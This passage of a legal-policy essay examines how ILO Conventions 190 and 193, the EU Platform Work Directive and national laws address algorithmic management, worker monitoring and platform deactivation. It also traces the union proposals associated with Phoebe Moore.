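Automated deactivation does not fit this definition well, because the platform applies a general rule and nobody need feel or express hostility towards the courier. However, De Stefano and colleagues were defining cyberbullying, and they do not argue that the Convention covers no other digital harm. Their work supports a narrower reading mainly because it focuses on cyberbullying. Much official work has a similar focus. Eurofound's *Workplace bullying, harassment and cyberbullying*, from the EU agency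 that studies working conditions, finds that most member states regard cyberbullying as an extension of traditional bullying or harassment. An ILO message on digital work, published by eTrade for all, likewise links Convention 190 to online harassment, bullying and abuse.

The best argument for this reading is its clarity. States must prohibit violence and harassment and provide for sanctions, and it is easier to punish someone for abusing a colleague than to say when a workload becomes an offence. The Recommendation also advises that perpetrators receive counselling or other measures, where appropriate, and help to return to work, which makes sense for a bullying manager but not for a rating threshold. There would also seem to be little point in listing work organisation among the factors that make violence more likely if it were itself violence.

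Supporters of the structural reading can answer that last point, since something can be harmful in itself and also lead to further harm. A threat, for example, counts as violence and harassment under Article 1 and may precede an assault. Their main argument is that the definition requires neither aggression nor a particular target, so a narrow reading has to add a requirement of hostility that the delegates did not write down. The definition covers practices that merely result in harm, including economic harm, and the suggested remedies include changes to policies.

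The wording allows the structural reading but does not require it. The ILO's secretariat cannot settle which reading is correct. The ILO's *Violence and harassment in the world of work* (2021) acknowledges that the organisation's constitution gives the secretariat no special authority to interpret Conventions. De Stefano and colleagues also stress that their opinions are not necessarily the ILO's.

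The duty to assess risks is a more dependable basis for acting on Moore's concerns. An employer can ask whether a delivery target provokes conflict without conceding that the target is violent. For example, Instacart shoppers' hurry led to tension with store employees. But if a target exhausts workers without making abuse more likely, an employer could argue that it falls under general health and safety law rather than this part of the Convention.

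### The paper's influence on the text

Moore's paper was meant to inform these negotiations, and parts of the Convention fit its argument. This is weak evidence of influence, because much of the relevant wording has an earlier source. The experts had written of "unacceptable behaviours and practices" likely to cause harm in 2016, and the 2017 questionnaire had mentioned digital communications. The ILO's draft conclusions were public by 12 March 2018, when Espinosa's notice *ILO Report V (2) on Violence in the world of work* (2018) asked employers' organisations for comments. The June 2018 conclusions, which Japan's union confederation Rengo later set out in English and Japanese in *「仕事の世界における暴力とハラスメント」基準設定委員会報告より、結論の英日対照表* (2018), already contain the definition's wording on behaviours, practices and likely harm, a year before the Convention was adopted.

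No source found so far shows that the paper changed the text. The footnotes to the ILO's introduction and commentary after the first discussion cite only ILO documents, and Moore's paper is not among them. Such a commentary would normally cite official records, so the omission is only weak evidence that the paper had no influence. If a delegate used the paper in debate, that would more likely appear in the committee's summary of proceedings, which runs to more than 1,400 paragraphs.

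In the summary of *The Build-Up to and Negotiations in the First ILO Standard-Setting Committee, 2018*, Pillinger and Runge (2024) attribute the shape of the draft and the strength of the workers' position to causes other than Moore's paper: the ILO's questionnaire and the report based on it, the international union campaign, the workers' negotiating strategy and the #MeToo movement. Pillinger had contributed to the same 2016 journal issue as Moore, so she was well placed to know Moore's work. Moore's paper could still have affected how some union delegates understood a word such as "practices", even if it changed none of the drafting.

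## What unions were advised to do, and the rules that followed, 2016–2026

No published account of the recommendations that Moore's 2018 paper made to unions has been found. *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers* (Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue, 2023) names it as one of two reports that treat the subject more fully, but does not describe its advice. The best guide to what Moore wanted unions to do is her earlier and later publications, starting with the checklist in her 2016 article with Akhtar on monitoring and structural violence.

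### The 2016 checklist

According to Data Centre Solutions, the checklist had five headings: openness, consent, consultation, private spaces and proportionality. The site does not explain them. Later union demands and official guidance help show what a union could ask for under each, but this is still partly inference.

Openness would mean telling workers what data the employer collects, who sees it and which decisions it affects. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has a checklist on which employers confirm that they have told workers the nature and extent of any monitoring and the reasons for it. A union would also want to know when the purpose of the monitoring changes, as it did with Ingrid's scanner.

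Consent is harder to secure, because a worker who refuses may lose the job. In *Phoebe Moore*, Neslen (2024) reported Moore's view that AI monitoring was intensifying struggles over consent. A union could ask for an alternative that workers can choose without penalty. The ICO, for example, expects employers who rely on consent for biometric sign-in to offer another method to workers who withhold it. Where no alternative exists, a signed form is weak evidence that a worker consented freely, and a collective agreement would probably protect people better.

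Through consultation, a union could ask to discuss a system before the employer buys it. The TUC, Britain's union confederation, wants a legal right for unions to be consulted on electronic monitoring and to agree to it in advance, which would amount to a veto. The British government has considered a weaker duty on employers to consult unions or elected staff representatives. Out-Law's *‘Consult first’ duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech* lists this duty as one of three options, alongside a statutory code and non-statutory guidance.

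"Private spaces" seems to mean places and times free of monitoring, such as toilets, breaks and evenings. In a survey for the TUC, 74% of working people said employers should not be allowed to monitor staff outside working hours, while 10% said they should be. People who work at home would need limits based more on time than on place, since they may live and work in the same rooms.

Proportionality means collecting no more data than the purpose requires. A delivery firm may need a courier's location during a job, but it has no obvious need for that location after the shift, or for the courier's heart rate at any time. Under this principle, a union can ask the employer to show that a less intrusive method would not work.

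Akhtar complained that firms too often chose technology because it was new, without considering what they or their employees needed. Moore called for an urgent review of the law on digital surveillance. Until then, she wanted responsible employers to adopt policies or codes of conduct. Such codes depend on the goodwill of the firms doing the monitoring. Her later proposals relied much more on legislation.

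### IG Metall's questions and the advice of 2019

*OSH and the Future of Work* describes a more practical approach taken by organisers in IG Metall's Better Work 2020 project in North Rhine-Westphalia. They visited companies that were introducing robots, worker monitoring, cloud computing and connected machines, and asked how the changes would affect workloads, whether work would become easier or harder and more or less stressful, and whether there would be more or less of it. Moore cites the 2018 ILO paper here, so the questions probably appeared there in some form.

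Asking these questions takes no technical knowledge and moves the discussion from the machine to the job. However, a manager has to answer with a forecast, and may sincerely say that work will get easier but turn out to be wrong. Organisers would therefore have to ask again once the system was running.

In 2019 Moore recommended that employers train workers at every stage, consult them whenever new technology arrives and keep a "human in command". One expert told her that works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff in German firms, were often unaware of what people analytics could do. An IG Metall specialist said that companies had usually left safety training to one or two safety officers, and that workers would lose new skills if the firm had no plan for using them. IG Metall reviewed its courses and found that they needed to cover psychosocial risks as well as the physical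 dangers of heavy industry.

Training has limits, since a worker who understands a scanner still has to meet its target. The "human in command" approach addresses the target itself by keeping people in charge of decisions. Moore took the phrase from De Stefano's work for the ILO, and the ILO's Global Commission on the Future of Work also used it. She says the Commission held that workplace decisions should never rely on data produced by algorithms. Taken literally, that would prevent a manager from basing a decision on an automatically generated sales chart. A more workable version would require a person who can understand the output, disagree with it and change the result.

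Moore also wanted workers represented where companies settle technical details. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting a standard for workplace dashboards and metrics, and representatives of the software company SAP were active on it. Moore's *Questioning occupational safety and health in the age of AI* argues that practitioners, unions and employers' bodies should take part too.

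After Convention 190 was adopted, ACTRAV published a policy brief for unions, ILO (2020), to which Jane Pillinger contributed. It advises them to campaign for ratification and to use the treaty's minimum standards in negotiations, workplace policies and risk assessments. The brief notes that gig workers often lack legal protection against violence and harassment because companies classify them as independent contractors. It also includes "psychosocial violence and harassment" among the conduct that the Convention covers. A union could quote this in support of the structural reading, though not as an authoritative interpretation.

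### Why one safety check is not enough

By 2023 Moore and her co-authors were calling for a new EU law. Cefaliello and colleagues mainly criticise "safety by design", the practice, drawn from industries such as cars and medicine, of finding and removing a product's dangers before it goes on sale. They argue that it suits algorithmic management poorly, because the danger depends on how an employer configures and uses the software, and because a system that learns can change its outputs without anyone reprogramming it.

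Suppose a warehouse program sets each month's picking target 2% above the previous month's average, and the staff, afraid for their jobs, barely meet it each time. After a year the target is about 27% higher, although nobody has changed the program. An inspector who approved the first month's target would have seen nothing wrong.

A careful designer could have foreseen this and capped the target, so the example also supports better checks at the start. Cefaliello and colleagues accept that early checks are necessary but also want later ones. They borrow the idea of "design for responsibility" from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Zoë Robaey, who propose that designers and users share responsibility for safety. At work, that would mean telling workers about a system's hazards and giving them a way to change how the employer uses it.

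They found the existing EU rules poorly suited to this task. The 1989 framework directive on health and safety covers most workplaces and requires employers to assess risks and consult workers about new technology, but it does not mention algorithmic management. The draft Platform Work Directive mentioned it but applied only to platforms. The draft AI Act applied more widely, but its drafters had paid little attention to the imbalance of power between employer and worker. A 2020 agreement between European unions and employers' organisations provided for human oversight of AI, but it was voluntary.

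Workers' representatives also had no legal way to make an employer reassess a system. The 1989 directive requires workers to report "serious and immediate danger", a description that fits a faulty machine much better than anxiety that builds up over months. Even after a deactivation, it would be difficult to prove a health risk rather than a loss of pay.

Cefaliello and colleagues go too far in saying that all these instruments assume designers can deal with every crucial risk in advance. The draft Platform Work Directive required platforms to monitor the effects of automated decisions regularly, and the draft AI Act required suppliers to keep their risk management up to date throughout a system's life. Their better point is that neither draft allowed workers' experience to trigger a new assessment.

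They proposed health and safety provisions for a separate directive on algorithmic management, to cover every employer:

- Employers would assess the risks, including psychosocial ones, when introducing or significantly changing a system, and monitor its effects regularly afterwards.
- They would consult workers or their representatives during planning, including about the choice of software.
- Workers could report problems inside the firm or to the authorities at any time, and a report of a significant risk would oblige the employer to reassess the system.
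- Employers could not use a system in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health.
- The staff who monitor the system would need the training and authority to override it, and the employer could not punish them for doing so.

The last provision makes "human in command" somewhat more concrete, because a supervisor who risks dismissal for contradicting the software has little command over it. "Undue pressure" remains vague, so inspectors or courts would have to decide when a demanding target becomes unlawful. The article also called for a directive on psychosocial risks in general, including those unrelated to software.

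### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. That deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to judge how national authorities will apply the directive.

The Directive meets many of the demands for platform workers. Platforms must explain their automated systems, evaluate the systems' effects with workers' representatives at least every two years, and consult those representatives about significant changes. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data when workers are neither working nor offering to work, which comes close to the "private spaces" proposed in 2016.

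The Directive's final text keeps the draft's duty to evaluate accident, ergonomic and psychosocial risks, along with its ban on undue pressure. It also requires reporting channels to protect workers from violence and harassment. *The ILO Debate on Algorithmic Management Will Define Worker Rights* (Silliman Bhattacharjee and Shivakumar, 2025) is therefore wrong to list health and safety among the issues the Directive does not address.

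The health provisions apply only to people in an employment relationship. The Directive makes this relationship easier to prove by presuming it exists when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. Genuinely self-employed couriers get the data and review rights but not the health protection, although they face the same dangers from rain and traffic.

### Convention 193

Convention 193 also protects the health of self-employed platform workers. The Conference adopted it in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). De Stefano assisted the workers' group in the negotiations and had prepared a draft treaty for the international union confederation, so his readings tend to favour workers.

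Article 4 requires states to prevent accidents, disease and other harm to platform workers' health, and to specify what governments, platforms and workers must each do. This closes the gap that Convention 190 left for self-employed couriers. Under Article 5, workers can leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger, without undue consequences. De Stefano's example is a rider who stops delivering in severe weather, the situation that had worried O'Neil.

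Article 6 requires protection against violence and harassment, including online abuse and abuse by customers. Such rules would clearly apply to a platform that keeps sending a cleaner to a home where she has reported threats. But the article does not define violence and harassment, so it is unclear whether a rating system or a delivery target can itself qualify.

The deactivated courier may no longer need an answer to that question. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work, and how far these systems affect their working conditions. Article 15 entitles the courier, on request, to a written explanation of a significant adverse decision and, "as appropriate", a review of a deactivation or of withheld pay. Article 17 prohibits deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. A courier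 deactivated because customers gave low ratings for a foreign accent has a fairly clear argument under Article 17. One deactivated over a restaurant's delays would depend on De Stefano's broader view that "unlawful" includes arbitrary or bad-faith decisions.

The meaning of "review" is also in dispute. Article 15 requires "appropriate human involvement", which De Stefano takes to mean a person who can examine the facts and reverse the outcome. An analysis on the website Bot Populi warns that, on a narrow interpretation, a person might approve the software's decision without examining it. De Stefano's reading makes better sense of the word, since running the same data through the same program again would hardly be a review. But the text does not specify the reviewer's powers, and the two sides' spokespersons negotiated this article behind closed doors, so there is little record of what they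 intended.

According to the same analysis, self-employed workers may not be able to use these rights, because under Article 15 states must take employment status into account. De Stefano has the stronger case on this point, because the Convention defines platform workers "regardless of their classification" and Article 15 gives the rights to platform workers as defined. Status can affect how the procedure works but should not remove it.

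The Convention addresses openness more fully than the other items on the 2016 checklist. Article 16 requires platforms to process personal data for the legitimate purpose for which they collected it, and lets workers request access, correction and erasure. This partly addresses proportionality, but the Convention contains no general right to refuse monitoring.

The treaty is not yet binding. It comes into force 12 months after two states ratify it, so it cannot take effect before mid-2027.

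### Employers' objections and what workers did not get

At the first negotiations, in June 2025, the employers' group, the United States and China argued that regulating algorithms went beyond the ILO's mandate. Silliman Bhattacharjee and Shivakumar report that employers and some governments feared conflicts with commercial and competition law and extra burdens on small firms. Workers' representatives and sympathetic governments replied that the algorithms determine pay, hours and discipline, which are ordinary matters of labour law. They also said the treaty would apply only to disguised employment, or to economic dependence great enough to amount to employment.

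The first reply answers the objection about the mandate well. The second no longer holds, because the text adopted after the negotiations also covers genuinely self-employed people. Employers who expected the treaty to extend to commercial contracts were right, whether or not it should.

Employers also resisted disclosure. A 2025 proposal would have given workers and their representatives access to the source code of platforms' algorithms. According to a Public Services International official writing on Bot Populi, the proposal so angered American employers that they urged their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose it. The official compares employers' argument for secrecy to that of nineteenth-century factory owners, who resisted inspection because the factory floor was private property. The comparison is fair as far as working conditions go, but a competitor could copy source code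 more easily than it could profit from a factory inspection.

The Bot Populi analysis suggests that governments require figures on how platforms distribute tasks, how often they deactivate workers and how often a review reverses the decision, broken down by group. Such figures could reveal discrimination without giving rivals much they could use. Unions may need them more than source code, because few organisers could read the code, and the code of a learning system reveals little about how it treats people in practice.

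The proposal for source code failed, and Article 24 requires states to protect commercially sensitive information. Workers' organisations must receive the information about automated systems that Article 13 requires, but they have no right to be consulted on how platforms design or change those systems. The Convention does not require audits, and states need only consider extending the minimum wage to self-employed workers. Workers also failed to secure a reference to the ILO's 2006 Recommendation on how to recognise an employment relationship.

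Delays in the talks left no time to adopt the accompanying Recommendation. Unions still hope to use it to specify what a proper explanation contains. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against the Convention, and fourteen others abstained, including Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

### Workers outside the platforms

Neither the Platform Work Directive nor Convention 193 would help Ingrid, who worked in an ordinary warehouse. Many conventional firms use management software too, so most of the people it affects probably work outside platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* proposes using the Convention's rules on explanation and review as a model for other workplaces, but acknowledges that some already have appeal procedures and may need different rules.

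The EU's general laws offer such workers partial protection. The data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so an employer may avoid the restriction by involving a manager, even one who nearly always follows the software. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and it bans emotion recognition there. In *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work*, Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon (2025) consider the Act heavily weighted towards business because it offers no way to reject AI outright. They call for resistance and worker-led governance, which goes much further than the codes of conduct Moore suggested to employers in 2016.

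The Australian state of New South Wales has come closer to what Cefaliello and colleagues proposed. It amended its safety law to cover risks from "digital work systems", including psychosocial risks, for all workers. Union safety representatives who suspect a breach can enter a workplace and inspect the system, with reasonable help from the employer.

Spain's Riders' Law entitles workers' representatives to learn the parameters and rules behind an employer's algorithms. The Public Services International official reports that unions have made little use of this right, because neither they nor the labour inspectorate has the expertise to deal with the systems.
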